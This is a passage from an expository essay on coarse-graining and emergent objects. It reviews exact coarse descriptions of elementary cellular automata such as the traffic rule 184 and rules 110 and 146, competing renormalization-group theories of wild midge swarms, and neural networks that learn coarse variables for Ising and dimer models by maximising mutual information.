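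Quinn and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They treat all the predictions a model can make as a surface and measure its width in different directions, which avoids the dependence on units. If the predictions vary smoothly with the conditions of the experiment, such as the time of measurement, then under certain further assumptions each successive width must be smaller by at least a constant factor. *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (2023), a philosophical critique, objects that this leaves unexplained why so many real systems satisfy the assumptions. I find the objection fair as a point about science in general. Their explanation also does not cover models that predict probabilities of whole patterns, such as the Ising model.

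 For the two physical models here the cause of the hierarchy is known, so the objection leaves those results standing.

The critique also describes a case in which such a reduction removes parts of a system. A standard model of how a growth factor sends signals inside a cell has 48 parameters and 15 equations, and researchers have reduced it to 12 parameters and 6 equations that fit the same data. In the full model, a protein called C3G acts on another called Erk through three intermediates, Rap1, BRaf and Mek, with eight parameters describing the chain. In the reduced model, C3G acts on Erk directly, with one parameter. A learner that could measure only C3G and Erk would lose nothing by leaving out the intermediates, but one that could also block Mek with a drug would see the signal stop and would need to include Mek in its description.

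## Traffic and cellular automata: what happens to individual objects

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together, in steps, by one fixed rule. The rule involves no chance, so a coarse description of an automaton is either exactly right or wrong, whereas the descriptions of the magnet and the diffusing cloud were right only on average. Some automata also contain moving objects that an observer can follow individually.

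In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automata, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, who classified them in the 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight outputs, from pattern 111 down to 000, as a binary number. Rule 184, for example, is 10111000. It models a one-lane road, in which a 1 is a car and a 0 is a stretch of empty road. At each step, a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise stays put.

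### The commuting test

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked which of the 256 rules have an exact coarse description. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a table to give each block a colour, with at least two different blocks sharing one. They then looked for a coarse rule that acts on the colours alone.

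There are two ways to get from a starting row to a later coarse picture: run the fine rule for N steps and then colour the blocks, or colour the blocks first and then run the coarse rule for one step. The coarse description passes the test if both give the same picture for every starting row. Mathematicians then say that the two operations commute. Time is coarsened by the same factor as length because influence travels at most one cell per fine step, and so at most one block per coarse step.

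A computer can check this completely by trying every pattern of three adjacent blocks, because a block's state after N steps depends only on the block itself and the blocks on either side. For blocks of two cells, there are 64 such patterns. The colouring fails if two patterns with the same three colours give the middle block different colours after N steps.

Kadanoff gave each box the colour of its majority, but Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed any colouring rule and tried every one for small blocks. They also required exact agreement, partly because an automaton has no small quantity like the ratio E/M_W in Fermi's theory from which to calculate the size of an error.

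### Cars and jams

A longer paper by the same pair, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), applies the test to rule 184 with blocks of two cells. A block is white if it holds no cars, grey if it holds one and black if it holds two. This colouring passes the test. In traffic terms, the coarse rule is that one car moves from one block to the next at each coarse step if the first block has a car and the next is not full.

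Two starting positions show what the colours leave out. Both are on a ring of eight cells, where cars that leave on the right come back on the left.

| Start | After two steps | Cars per block at the start | Cars per block after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 10 00 10 | 10 10 10 01 | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 11 01 00 10 | 01 01 01 01 | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The two starting arrangements differ only in the position of the car in the second block. Their coarse descriptions are the same at the start and at the end, although the cars finish in different cells.

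The coarse learner can still keep track of individual cars. Cars never overtake on a single lane, and the coarse rule fixes how many cross each block boundary, so a learner that numbered the cars at the start could say which block each one was in at any later coarse step. It would be unsure only which of the block's two cells the car occupied. Even a learner that had never seen a car could notice that the total never changes if white counts as 0, grey as 1 and black as 2. It might infer that something on the road comes in whole units.

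Jams survive better than exact positions. Suppose 20 cars stand nose to tail, and every other cell is occupied on the road behind and ahead of them. At each step the front car drives off and another joins the back, so the jam keeps its length and drifts backwards by one cell. After 20 steps it contains none of its original cars. In the coarse picture, the jam is a stretch of nine or ten black blocks that drifts backwards by one block per coarse step. A learner at either resolution would find the same jam, in the same place to within a block, and predict the same motion.

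Very small jams can still disappear. In the first row of the table, the cars in the eighth and first cells are next to each other on the ring, so the one behind has to wait for a step. In the second row, every car is free to move, yet both roads are uniformly grey. Three cars in a row always fill at least one block, so only a jam of two can disappear, and only if it straddles a block boundary. The small islands in Kadanoff's boxes similarly depended on where the boxes were placed.

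With larger blocks, the coarse description has to record more than the number of cars. Take a block of four cells with two cars in it and empty road ahead. Both cars leave the block within four steps from any starting arrangement except 1100, where the rear car loses a step waiting for the one in front and is still inside. The coarse description therefore needs a separate colour for 1100. Israeli and Goldenfeld found six colours for blocks of four cells, which have 16 patterns, and their formula gives 21 colours for blocks of ten cells, which have 1,024. The coarse description drops nearly all the detail, but a learner still has to register something about how the cars are bunched.

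### Detail that dies out and detail that stays hidden

Under rule 146, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random and never settles down. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. This grouping passes the test, and the coarse rule is rule 128, one of the simplest, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Under rule 128, black patches shrink by one cell at each end per step until they disappear.

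The reason is that under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five. Large black patches therefore never form or grow, whatever the rest of the row is doing, so the coarse rule only has to track how they shrink. If each cell starts out black or white at random, one block in eight is black at first, one in 512 after three steps and one in about 33,000 after six. The coarse learner sees sharp-edged patches shrink and disappear, leaving a mostly empty row, while the fine learner continues to see activity everywhere.

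Rule 146 also has a much more detailed coarse version. Of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, two pairs can each share a colour, which leaves 62 colours. Swapping one block of a pair for the other in the starting row changes the history for only a few steps, so the distinction has no lasting effect. With blocks of eleven cells, colourings of this kind can eliminate 652 of the 2,048 states.

The reduction to rule 128 discards differences that grow, unlike the terms neglected in Fermi's theory. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a starting row without changing the colour of any block, the difference spread without limit, much as a small change does in a chaotic system, but the coarse picture stayed the same. The coarse description is exact because these differences can never create or destroy a black block.

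Israeli and Goldenfeld call detail of the first kind irrelevant and detail of the second kind relevant. These terms describe a detail's effect on the fine row's own future, not whether a coupling shrinks or grows under the renormalization group. They write that "redundant" becomes "a subjective qualifier" for the second kind, since it depends on which aspects of the fine behaviour someone wants the coarse description to capture. Most of the detail that the traffic colours discard is of this second kind. For example, a car that starts one cell further along an empty road stays one cell further along permanently, so discarding that detail loses information that matters to anyone who cares about single cells.

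A learner could discover the first kind of redundancy without having a particular goal, since it only has to notice that starting with one block rather than another never makes a lasting difference. But this helps it little, since the large simplifications in rules 146 and 110 come from the second kind.

### What a pass is worth

Rule 110 has the richest behaviour of the three. Localised patterns called particles travel across a regular striped background and change one another when they collide. They can be arranged to carry out any computation. The same is true of patterns in the Game of Life, the two-dimensional automaton the philosopher Daniel Dennett used to discuss whether patterns are real. No method can answer every question about rule 110's long-term future, even in principle.

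Rule 110 nevertheless passes the test in two different ways. With blocks of six cells, two of the 64 possible blocks can share a colour, leaving 63 colours and preserving almost everything, including the particles. With blocks of five cells, the block 01010 can be coloured black and all others white. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row, and the coarse picture is entirely white from the first step on. The coarse rule is therefore rule 0, which turns every cell white. It predicts the coarse picture perfectly, but that picture preserves nothing of interest.

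Altogether, Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of each made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. They did not know whether the failure came from "limited computing power or from something deeper", but in the longer paper they suspected the former.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds because it includes reductions to rule 0. Any rule that can never produce some pattern can be reduced to rule 0 the way rule 110 can, once the blocks are long enough to contain that pattern, and 226 of the 256 rules are of this kind. The other 14 of the 240 only copy, flip or add up cells (with 1 + 1 counting as 0), and simple colourings work for them.

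In each of the remaining 16 rules, changing one particular outer neighbour (the left one for rule 30) always changes the result. Anyone can therefore work backwards from any pattern, cell by cell from one end, to a row that produces it, so every pattern can be produced. This rules out the easy option of reducing these rules to rule 0, however much computing power is available. A search with more computing power might still find a more informative coarse description, if one exists.

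Later algorithms have extended the search. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, report that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, looked for reductions from one elementary rule to another, which Israeli and Goldenfeld had searched completely for blocks of up to four cells. Blocks of seven cells have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible two-colour colourings, too many to try one at a time, so Song and Grochow's program fixes the colours one by one and abandons a colouring as soon as it leads to a contradiction. It found 56 new reductions with blocks of five or six cells, none with blocks of seven, and still none for the same 16 rules.

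Of the 56 new reductions, 32 lead to rule 0 or rule 255, its all-black counterpart. Another 12 lead to rule 204, which leaves every cell unchanged. These 12 are more interesting for the question of objects, because the coarse cells record something in the fine row that stays in place for ever. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a similar case in an automaton with 14 states per cell that can imitate any other automaton. After they suitably filled the gaps in its rule table, blocks of two cells gave a four-colour version that never changes. It shows three kinds of lasting structure but none of the more complicated activity around them.

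Israeli and Goldenfeld had a general explanation for why coarse descriptions are so common. The rule for blocks has an enormous table, but the table contains no more information than the eight outputs it was computed from, so it must have many regularities that a colouring can use. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a two-colour coarse version, compared with one in 16 million random rules with four states per cell. To check that unreachable patterns did not fully explain this, they also generated random rules from short recipes and allowed only colourings that made half the states black. The simpler the recipe, the more often a colouring passed. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, and they call the link a conjecture.

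A coarse description can also be useful when it fails the test. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata* (2008), measured how much information coarse rows share with fine ones. In rule 162, one of their examples, each cell copies its right-hand neighbour, except that the pattern 011 gives 0. Long black runs break up, and what remains slides left. Grouping the cells into blocks of two reduces rule 162 exactly to rule 128, which follows solid patches as they die out. A different colouring of the blocks leads to rule 170, in which everything slides left. This second description fails the test because it can be wrong while the long runs are breaking up.

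| Coarse version of rule 162 | Passes the test? | Shared information after 4 coarse steps | After 10 coarse steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 (shrinking patches) | Yes | 0.276 | 0.093 |
| Rule 170 (sliding patterns) | No | 1.879 | 1.825 |

By the tenth coarse step, the inexact description shares about 20 times as much information with the fine row as the exact one does. Requiring a description to hold for every starting row rules out one that is right about everything that lasts. Concepts of everyday objects would fail this requirement for the same reason. The concept of a table, for example, doesn't help predict what happens to a table in a furnace. Weeks and colleagues make a similar comparison with physical properties that exist only within a certain temperature range.

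A coarse description can be blank even when the original system contains structure. Rule 18 looks random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld report a reduction of it to rule 0, which turns every cell white. But other researchers had found order in rule 18 by looking for repeating patterns instead of colouring blocks, as Pita (2026) describes in *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata*. In most of the row, every other cell is white, and the cells in between can be either colour. Where two such regions meet out of step, the boundary between them wanders at random like a particle. Nobody has found such regions for rule 30, one of the 16, so there are no known boundaries to follow.

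Pita also shows that a rule's table partly indicates where independent regions can occur. For some local patterns, the table lets two neighbouring cells update without depending on a shared input. Lasting independent regions tend to be more common in rules with more of these patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across the 88 rules that remain after removing mirror images and colour swaps.

### Different objects in one system

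If the choice of what to discard is partly subjective, two learners could choose differently and both be right. Israeli and Goldenfeld give a simple example, an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. A learner that registers only letters sees particles moving and colliding, while one that registers only digits sees patches shrink and vanish. Both descriptions are exact, but neither learner could work out the other's objects from its own description.

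The same thing can happen in a system with no visible division into parts, which matters because one could object that the example above is two systems in the same place, and that a better-informed learner would say so. Under rule 160, a cell becomes black if both its neighbours are black. After two steps, a cell is therefore black only if it and the cells two places to its left and right were black. If the row is divided into pairs, the left cells then depend only on left cells and the right cells only on right cells, and each set follows rule 128 by itself, with one coarse step for every two steps of rule 160. If the row starts white except for the left cells of ten neighbouring pairs, a learner that registers left cells sees a black patch ten cells wide, which loses a cell at each end per coarse step and is gone after five. A learner that registers right cells sees an empty row throughout,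 although both learners look at blocks of the same size and neither makes a mistake.

Rule 160 still amounts to two separate systems woven together, which makes it easier to dismiss than rule 150. Under rule 150, a cell becomes black if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are black, so left and right cells affect each other at every step. Over two steps these effects cancel in pairs, and left cells again depend only on left cells. Weeks and colleagues found six exact ways of reducing rule 150 to itself with blocks of two cells. These amount to recording the left cell, the right cell, or whether the two differ, each with the colours either way round. If the row starts with one black cell, on the left of its pair, a learner that records left cells sees a pattern spread outwards without end, while one that records right cells sees nothing. This separation exists only for learners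 that look at every second step. One that looked at every step would see a single connected system, so how often a learner looks can determine how many independent things it finds.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study the general case, including systems with randomness. A coarse description meets their criterion if knowing the fine state does not improve predictions of the coarse state beyond what the coarse history allows. They prove that the descriptions of a system that meet this criterion form a lattice, an ordering in which some descriptions are coarser versions of others and some pairs, like the letters and the digits, cannot be ranked. They also warn against counting every description in the lattice as a separate level of the system. Two descriptions should count as one if each can be computed from the other, and a description that registers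 only random noise meets the criterion but captures no structure. Neither warning applies to the letters and the digits.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that coarse descriptions depend on both the system and the observer. The fine rule determines which colourings pass, and the observer chooses among them according to its interests. For rule 184, this means the jam is a robust object, at least among learners that register how many cars each stretch of road holds. In rule 150, a learner that registers only right cells could make perfect predictions for ever, so no error would prompt it to look for the pattern spreading through the left cells.

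## Midge swarms: a theory of the group without the individual

The cars of rule 184 follow a rule that can be written in eight digits, but nobody has such a rule for a midge. A midge is a small fly that hears and sees its surroundings and steers with its wings, so it has an agent boundary. Male midges gather at dusk over a marker, such as a puddle or a dark patch of ground, and hover in a swarm that attracts females. Physicists in Rome have used the renormalization group to build a theory of these swarms in which no individual midge appears.

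### What the cameras recorded

Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2014), in *Collective Behaviour without Collective Order in Wild Swarms of Midges*, filmed swarms in the parks of Rome with three synchronised cameras and reconstructed the path of each insect. They wanted to know whether the midges influence one another at all, since each might be circling a visual marker and ignoring the rest. A simulation of independent particles on springs looks much like a real swarm.

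Attanasi and colleagues took each midge's velocity, subtracted the part due to the whole swarm drifting, rotating or expanding, and compared the remainders for pairs of midges at various distances. The remainders were unrelated in the simulated crowd, but in the real swarms they tended to point the same way, even for midges much farther apart than nearest neighbours. Yet the swarms had almost no common direction of flight. The usual measure of alignment, which is 1 when all the insects fly in the same direction, averaged about 0.2.

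*Finite-size scaling as a way to probe near-criticality in natural swarms* (Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues, 2014) reports that in swarms of 100 to 600 midges, the correlation length grew in proportion to the width of the swarm. In a magnet held slightly above its critical temperature, by contrast, the correlation length stops growing once the sample is large enough. The larger swarms were also more tightly packed, and the paper concludes that size and spacing adjust to each other, which keeps a swarm near a critical point. The data do not show whether midges move closer together as their number rises or whether a swarm grows only until its spacing can no longer sustain the correlations.

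Cavagna, Conti and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic scaling in natural swarms*, measured the relaxation time of 30 swarms, which is roughly how long a pattern of velocity fluctuations lasts. The relaxation time grew as the correlation length to the power *z*, with *z* = 1.12 ± 0.16. This means the relaxation time slightly more than doubles when the correlation length doubles.

### Turning with and without inertia

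The standard model of moving groups, which Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995, resembles a magnet whose spins move through space. Each particle moves at constant speed and at every step takes the average direction of its neighbours within a fixed distance, with some random error. In three-dimensional simulations of this model, Cavagna and colleagues found *z* = 1.96 ± 0.04 near the point where a common direction emerges, so doubling the correlation length nearly quadruples the relaxation time. This is a much larger increase than in midge swarms.

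The Vicsek model also gets the start of the decay in correlations wrong. In the model, correlations decay exponentially from the first moment, whereas in real swarms they stay almost flat for a while before they fall. We would expect exponential decay if the pull of its neighbours set a particle's direction immediately. The flat start means that a midge that has begun to turn tends to keep turning.

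The inertial spin model supplies that tendency. Physicists developed it for starling flocks, in which a turn spreads through the flock at a steady speed with little damping. Each particle has a velocity **v** and a second quantity **s**, its spin, which sets how fast and about which axis the velocity turns. Cavagna, Cristín and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Laplacian thermostat for flocks and swarms*, write the model as

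d**v**/dt = (1/χ) **s** × **v**

d**s**/dt = **v** × **F** − (η/χ) **s** + noise

where **F** is the pull of the neighbours, proportional to the sum of their velocities, χ is the turning inertia and η is a friction that damps turning. The neighbours change the spin, and the spin then changes the velocity. If η is very large, the spin has no time to build up and the Vicsek model comes back.

Without friction and noise, the total spin of the group never changes, because the contributions from each pair of midges cancel. The pull of midge 2 on midge 1 contributes **v**₁ × **v**₂, and the pull of midge 1 on midge 2 contributes **v**₂ × **v**₁. Fluctuations in a conserved quantity can't disappear locally and have to spread elsewhere, so this conservation law strongly affects the value of *z*.

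### The calculation near four dimensions

In *Dynamical renormalization group approach to the collective behaviour of swarms* (2019), Cavagna, Di Carlo and colleagues began with a simplified case in which the particles turn but never change neighbours. They replaced the particles with two fields, which give the average velocity and average spin near each point in space. They then averaged over the shortest wavelengths, as Wilson had done for magnets. After that they rescaled length and time, and repeated both steps.

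The equations are too hard to solve directly in three dimensions. In four, the coupling *f* between velocity and spin is marginal, and in 4 − ε dimensions, with ε small, it grows slowly until the fluctuations stop it. Once the other parameters have settled, a step that coarsens lengths by a factor *b* changes it to

*f*′ = *f* × *b*^ε × (1 − *f* ln *b*)

For small steps, the growth and the reduction balance when *f* = ε. The exponent at that fixed point is *z* = 2 − *f*/2, or 2 − ε/2. Real space has three dimensions, so ε = 1 and *z* = 1.5.

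In *Natural Swarms in 3.99 Dimensions* (2021), Cavagna, Di Carlo and colleagues let the particles fly, so that each keeps meeting new neighbours. A full theory would then need density as a third field, which made the calculation unmanageable, so they treated the swarm as an incompressible fluid, equally dense everywhere. They also had a physical reason to do this, because wild swarms follow scaling laws, whereas in a large enough system whose density can vary, the change from disorder to order is abrupt and produces none. To first order in ε, the calculation has 65 terms and leads to four fixed points.

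| Do particles change neighbours? | Turning inertia? | *z* in three dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | Ordinary magnets |
| No | Yes | 1.5 | Antiferromagnets, superfluid helium |
| Yes | No | 1.73 | Incompressible flocks without inertia |
| Yes | Yes | 1.35 | Proposed for midge swarms |

The last fixed point was new. It is unstable because friction on turning is a relevant parameter, growing about 2.5-fold with each doubling of length. The value *z* = 1.35 therefore holds only up to a certain size, and a larger swarm would lose its inertia and have *z* = 1.73. Cavagna and colleagues argue that real swarms never get that large, because their correlation curves start flat, which shows that friction is still weak at the scale of the whole swarm.

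To compare the calculation with nature, Cavagna and colleagues added eight swarms, including one of 780 midges, to the earlier data and obtained *z* = 1.37 ± 0.11. Simulations of the inertial spin model gave 1.35 ± 0.04, as did the 2024 version, in which even the noise and damping conserve the total spin. The simulations are a good check on the calculation, whose approximations the researchers call "rather uncontrolled" because ε = 1 is not small. However, the simulations do not test whether midges behave like the simulated particles.

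The field measurement lies almost six standard errors below 2 and more than three below 1.73, but only about 1.2 from 1.5. It therefore supports turning inertia much more strongly than it supports the new fixed point over the older one with fixed neighbours. The better argument for the new fixed point is that midges in the films change neighbours about as quickly as their velocities lose correlation, so a theory with fixed neighbours leaves out a process that happens on the same timescale.

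### What has dropped out

If two midges with the same velocity and spin swapped places, neither field would change, so the theory does not distinguish individual midges. It replaces the nervous system and the senses with a few numbers, such as the strength of alignment and the turning inertia. It also leaves out species. The swarms filmed for the first 2014 paper belonged to three species from two families, and the later analyses also pool species. If the theory is right, universality means that such differences do not affect *z*.

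Individual midges may not even align with one another. Attanasi and colleagues warn that insects which only attract and repel one another might produce similar correlations. They call the alignment "effective", meaning that the group moves as if its members aligned.

A theory that treats the members of a swarm as interchangeable particles can miss differences between individuals. In *Experimental evidence of male–male interaction in laboratory swarms of Anopheles gambiae mosquitoes*, Iacomelli, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tracked 30 swarms of 80 to 400 males in a large cage. Each mosquito looped around its own spot, within about an eighth of the swarm's volume, and kept its own typical speed. The spread in average speed was up to ten times what chance would produce among identical insects. Nearby mosquitoes still matched speeds to some extent. When the researchers shuffled each insect's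 speeds in time and left the positions unchanged, the total correlation fell by at least half.

Iacomelli and colleagues suggest that a mosquito may be unable to perceive small differences in speed, and so corrects only the larger ones. If so, the insects' own limited resolution helps preserve their individuality. The finding comes from one laboratory strain of mosquito and may not apply to wild midges, but it shows that differences between members of a swarm can last, which neither of the Rome calculations allows for.

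### The 2026 criticism

Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026) argue in *Collective animal motion* that agreement on *z* is not enough, and they point to two other critical exponents. The theory gives 0.748 for ν, the exponent for the correlation length, compared with a measured value of 0.35 ± 0.1. It gives 1.171 for γ, the exponent for the total amount of correlation, compared with a measured value of 0.9 ± 0.2.

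This objection rests mostly on ν, which is four standard errors off, while γ is off by less than one and a half. But ν is also harder to measure, because it depends on how far each swarm's spacing is from the critical spacing, which Attanasi and colleagues had to estimate from the same scattered data. To compare species, they also had to assume that midges sense one another over a distance proportional to body length. They described their exponents as "far from conclusive" and said that different fits would work equally well. The mismatch counts against the theory, but the measurement is too uncertain to refute it.

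The measured *z* depends on how one fits a line to the data. Ordinary least squares, which assumes that only the relaxation time contains errors, gives 1.16 ± 0.12. Reduced major axis regression, which treats errors in both quantities alike, gives 1.37. Cavagna and colleagues switched to the second method in the same paper that announced the prediction of 1.35. Their reason is sound, since errors in the correlation length make least squares underestimate the slope. But if all the error were in the correlation length, the same data would imply a slope of about 1.62, and the reduced major axis value is the geometric mean of 1.16 and 1.62. Fits that used estimates of the actual errors gave 1.32 and 1.34, each ± 0.18, so the data favour a value near the prediction but do not determine it precisely.

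The swarms in the data also span a small range of sizes, from 69 to 781 midges. At equal density, the largest would be only 2.2 times as wide as the smallest. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo cite a proposed standard that a power law should span at least two orders of magnitude.

When time is divided by the correlation length to the power *z*, the correlation curves of all swarms should coincide. Another objection is that they do so only up to about four units of this rescaled time. Cavagna and colleagues had attributed the later scatter to noise, because a film of a few seconds contains few pairs of moments that are far apart. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo think it arises because swarms have several timescales. Longer films should help to decide, since they would reduce the noise but not any real differences between swarms.

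Laboratory swarms are the hardest for every theory to explain. In still air and steady conditions, midge velocities are correlated over only about three body lengths. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of criticality in living systems, suggested that long-range correlations might need natural conditions or larger swarms. The mosquito experiment gives some support to the idea that size matters, because the long-range correlations in speed would have gone unnoticed in swarms of fewer than 80. But even the large mosquito swarms had no significant correlation in flight direction, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

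Other experimenters have produced long-range correlations in laboratory swarms by disturbing them. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo caution that insects can appear correlated because they respond separately to the same disturbance. This may also happen in wild swarms, since subtracting drift, rotation and expansion removes the simplest effects of a breeze but perhaps not all of them.

### A model with a centre

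Bonilla and González-Albaladejo's own model adds a spring to the Vicsek model. At each step a particle takes the direction of

(sum of neighbours' velocities) − β × (its position relative to the centre)

with some random error, where β is the strength of the spring. The spring stands for whatever holds the swarm over its marker. In González-Albaladejo and Bonilla (2023), *Power laws of natural swarms are fingerprints of an extended critical region*, they found that when the spring is weak the particles move chaotically and the correlation length is proportional to the size of the swarm. This happens along several lines in the space of noise and spring strength, and the lines merge at β = 0 as the number of particles goes to infinity. In 2026 they halved the vertical spring strength, which makes the swarm taller than it is wide, as many real ones are.

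| | ν | γ | *z*, least squares | *z*, reduced major axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild swarms | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.16 ± 0.12 | 1.37 ± 0.11 |
| Inertial theory | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Confined model | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 1.17 ± 0.15 | 1.33 ± 0.15 |

The confined model matches every column and also reproduces the flat start and the partial agreement of the curves. However, its values of *z* come from a mixture of simulations with different noise and spring strengths, meant to imitate field data gathered over years, in different weather and from different species. In the earlier model with equal springs, simulations along a single line gave 1.01 by either method, and mixing raised this to 1.15 or 1.33. Because the modellers chose the mixture, the agreement is less impressive than it looks. This is also a problem for the Rome group, because the exponent measured in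 the field may partly reflect the mixing of unlike swarms.

The confined model has not solved the laboratory problem either. In *Whodunnit?* (February 2026), Bonilla and González-Albaladejo hoped that unequal springs might explain why laboratory and wild swarms differ. By November they had tried two ways of reproducing the laboratory data. With no interaction between midges, the model produced layers in the horizontal direction instead of the vertical. With interaction, the midges' flight directions were too closely aligned. Direct evidence of the chaotic transition in real swarms is also lacking.

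The Rome group does not seem to have replied to the November paper, which is only a month old. In 2024 Cavagna and colleagues acknowledged that the Vicsek model can behave differently with a confining force, but they kept to boxes without walls. The group had already tested confinement in 2014, when Attanasi and colleagues added a central spring to their Vicsek simulations and reported that it made no difference to the scaling. The dispute is therefore partly about which region of a shared model describes real swarms. For now, the flat start rules out the plain Vicsek model, but *z* does not distinguish turning inertia from confinement.

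### The edge of a swarm

If either theory is right, a learner that only had to predict how long a disturbance lasts in a swarm of a given width could ignore individual insects. It is much less clear that such a learner could have found the theory. A swarm of 780 midges is only about nine insects across, so about three doublings of length separate the insect from the swarm, whereas the scales in Fermi's theory are separated by a factor of 80,000. Any patch large enough to average over many midges would take up much of the swarm.

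The physicists instead started with individuals. They tracked each insect at 170 frames a second and calculated correlations from the separate paths. They chose velocity and spin as fields because they already had a model of how one animal turns in response to its neighbours. A learner that could follow only the average velocity of a few patches might recover part of the theory. From the flat start, it could infer that velocity alone does not determine what happens next and that some further variable keeps a turn going, but it could not infer from that variable that the swarm is made of insects.

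The inertial theory also gives the swarm no edge. It describes a uniform medium, and in its simulations a particle that leaves one side of the box returns on the other. The size of the swarm only limits how far the renormalization group flow can run. A real swarm has a dense core and a thinner surrounding cloud that insects join and leave, and it moves if someone moves the marker. The swarm in the confined model has an edge only because the spring is built into the model.

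Whether that edge is an object boundary depends on what holds the midges in place. If each midge is attracted to the marker on the ground and not to the other midges, the swarm is not an object. Attanasi and colleagues' independent particles on springs form a cloud of this kind. A learner that registered only positions would draw the same boundary around that cloud as around a wild swarm, and would need velocities to discover that the wild midges influence one another. Velocities help little in quiet laboratory swarms, because the midges there are tightly bound to the swarm but only weakly correlated with each other. In some theories of these swarms, the pull towards the centre comes from the other midges, which would make the swarm an object. A learner could test this by removing half of the midges and checking whether the pull on the rest weakened.

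## Programs that find their own coarse variables

Kadanoff chose the majority vote for his boxes in advance, and the physicists who studied midges chose velocity and spin. Computer programs can now make some of these choices from data. Two kinds of program do this using mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, but they would treat some very simple objects in opposite ways.

### What a block reveals about its surroundings

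In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) proposed a general rule for coarse-graining, to keep the information a small region carries about distant parts of the system. Their program takes a small block of a grid, ignores a strip around it called the buffer, and treats everything beyond the buffer as the surroundings. It then learns a short summary of the block that has as much mutual information as possible with the surroundings. In the simplest case, the summary is a single up-or-down value.

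Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a summary H and surroundings E it is

I(H : E) = Σ P(h, e) × log₂ [P(h, e) / (P(h) × P(e))]

where the sum runs over all possible values h and e. If H and E are independent, P(h, e) equals P(h) × P(e), so every logarithm is zero. Two fair coins that always agree share one bit. In the one-dimensional magnet with K = 1, a spin shares 0.47 bits with its neighbour but only 0.08 bits with a spin four sites away.

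The buffer keeps short-range detail out of the summary. Without it, the program could score well by recording features of the block that affect only neighboring sites. The summary also has to be smaller than the block. Otherwise the program could just copy the whole block, since no summary can share more information with the surroundings than a complete copy does.

The program receives only a large set of snapshots of the system, not the couplings. Two neural networks learn the probabilities of different patterns, one for the block alone and one for the block with its surroundings. A third network computes a weighted sum of the sites in the block, which sets the probability that the summary points up. Training adjusts the weights to increase the mutual information between the summary and the surroundings.

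For a two-dimensional Ising magnet and blocks of two sites by two, the program found four equal weights, which amounts to Kadanoff's majority vote. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel allowed four outputs, each output copied one site, as it should. They also applied the procedure up to four times in succession to grids of 128 by 128 sites, halving the width each time. The effective temperature moved away from its critical value at each step, as theory predicts, and the dividing line between cooling and heating gave the critical temperature to within 1%. They estimated the correlation-length exponent as 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. The margin is wide, but it excludes the 1/2 predicted by Landau's older theory.

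### Dominoes and noise

The coarse variables of a magnet look like the original spins, so the dimer model was a harder test. In this model, dominoes cover a square grid so that each site lies under one end of exactly one domino. Physicists already knew that the right large-scale variables behave like an electric field rather than like dominoes. One can picture the field by colouring the sites like a chessboard and drawing an arrow along each domino from its black site to its white one. When the dominoes lie like bricks in a wall, the arrows all point the same way and the field is strong, but when they lie in straight stacks, the arrows alternate and cancel. Since every site has exactly one domino, the field lines can't begin or end inside the grid, so the field in one region affects the field far away.

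With blocks of eight by eight sites and two outputs, the program found weights that make one output measure the vertical field and the other the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields. It had received only pictures of dominoes. Each domino is a rigid pair of sites and the nearest thing to an object in the fine description, but the coarse description has no variable for a single domino. It gives only the average direction of the arrows in a region.

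Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added noise with a conspicuous regular pattern. They placed extra spins on the grid in pairs, with a strong coupling inside each pair and no coupling to the dominoes or to other pairs. The program gave the extra spins weights of zero. These couplings make each pair an almost perfect object by the definition of an object boundary, but they also mean that a pair carries no information about the rest of the grid. A learner that keeps only what matters at a distance would therefore discard the most sharply bounded objects in this system.

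The result also depends on the training objective. Standard training makes this type of network reproduce the probabilities of the patterns in its training data. For the dimer model, this produced weights that did not measure the field at all. Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that standard training does not in general carry out the renormalization group, contrary to earlier claims.

### How the summary changes with temperature and distance

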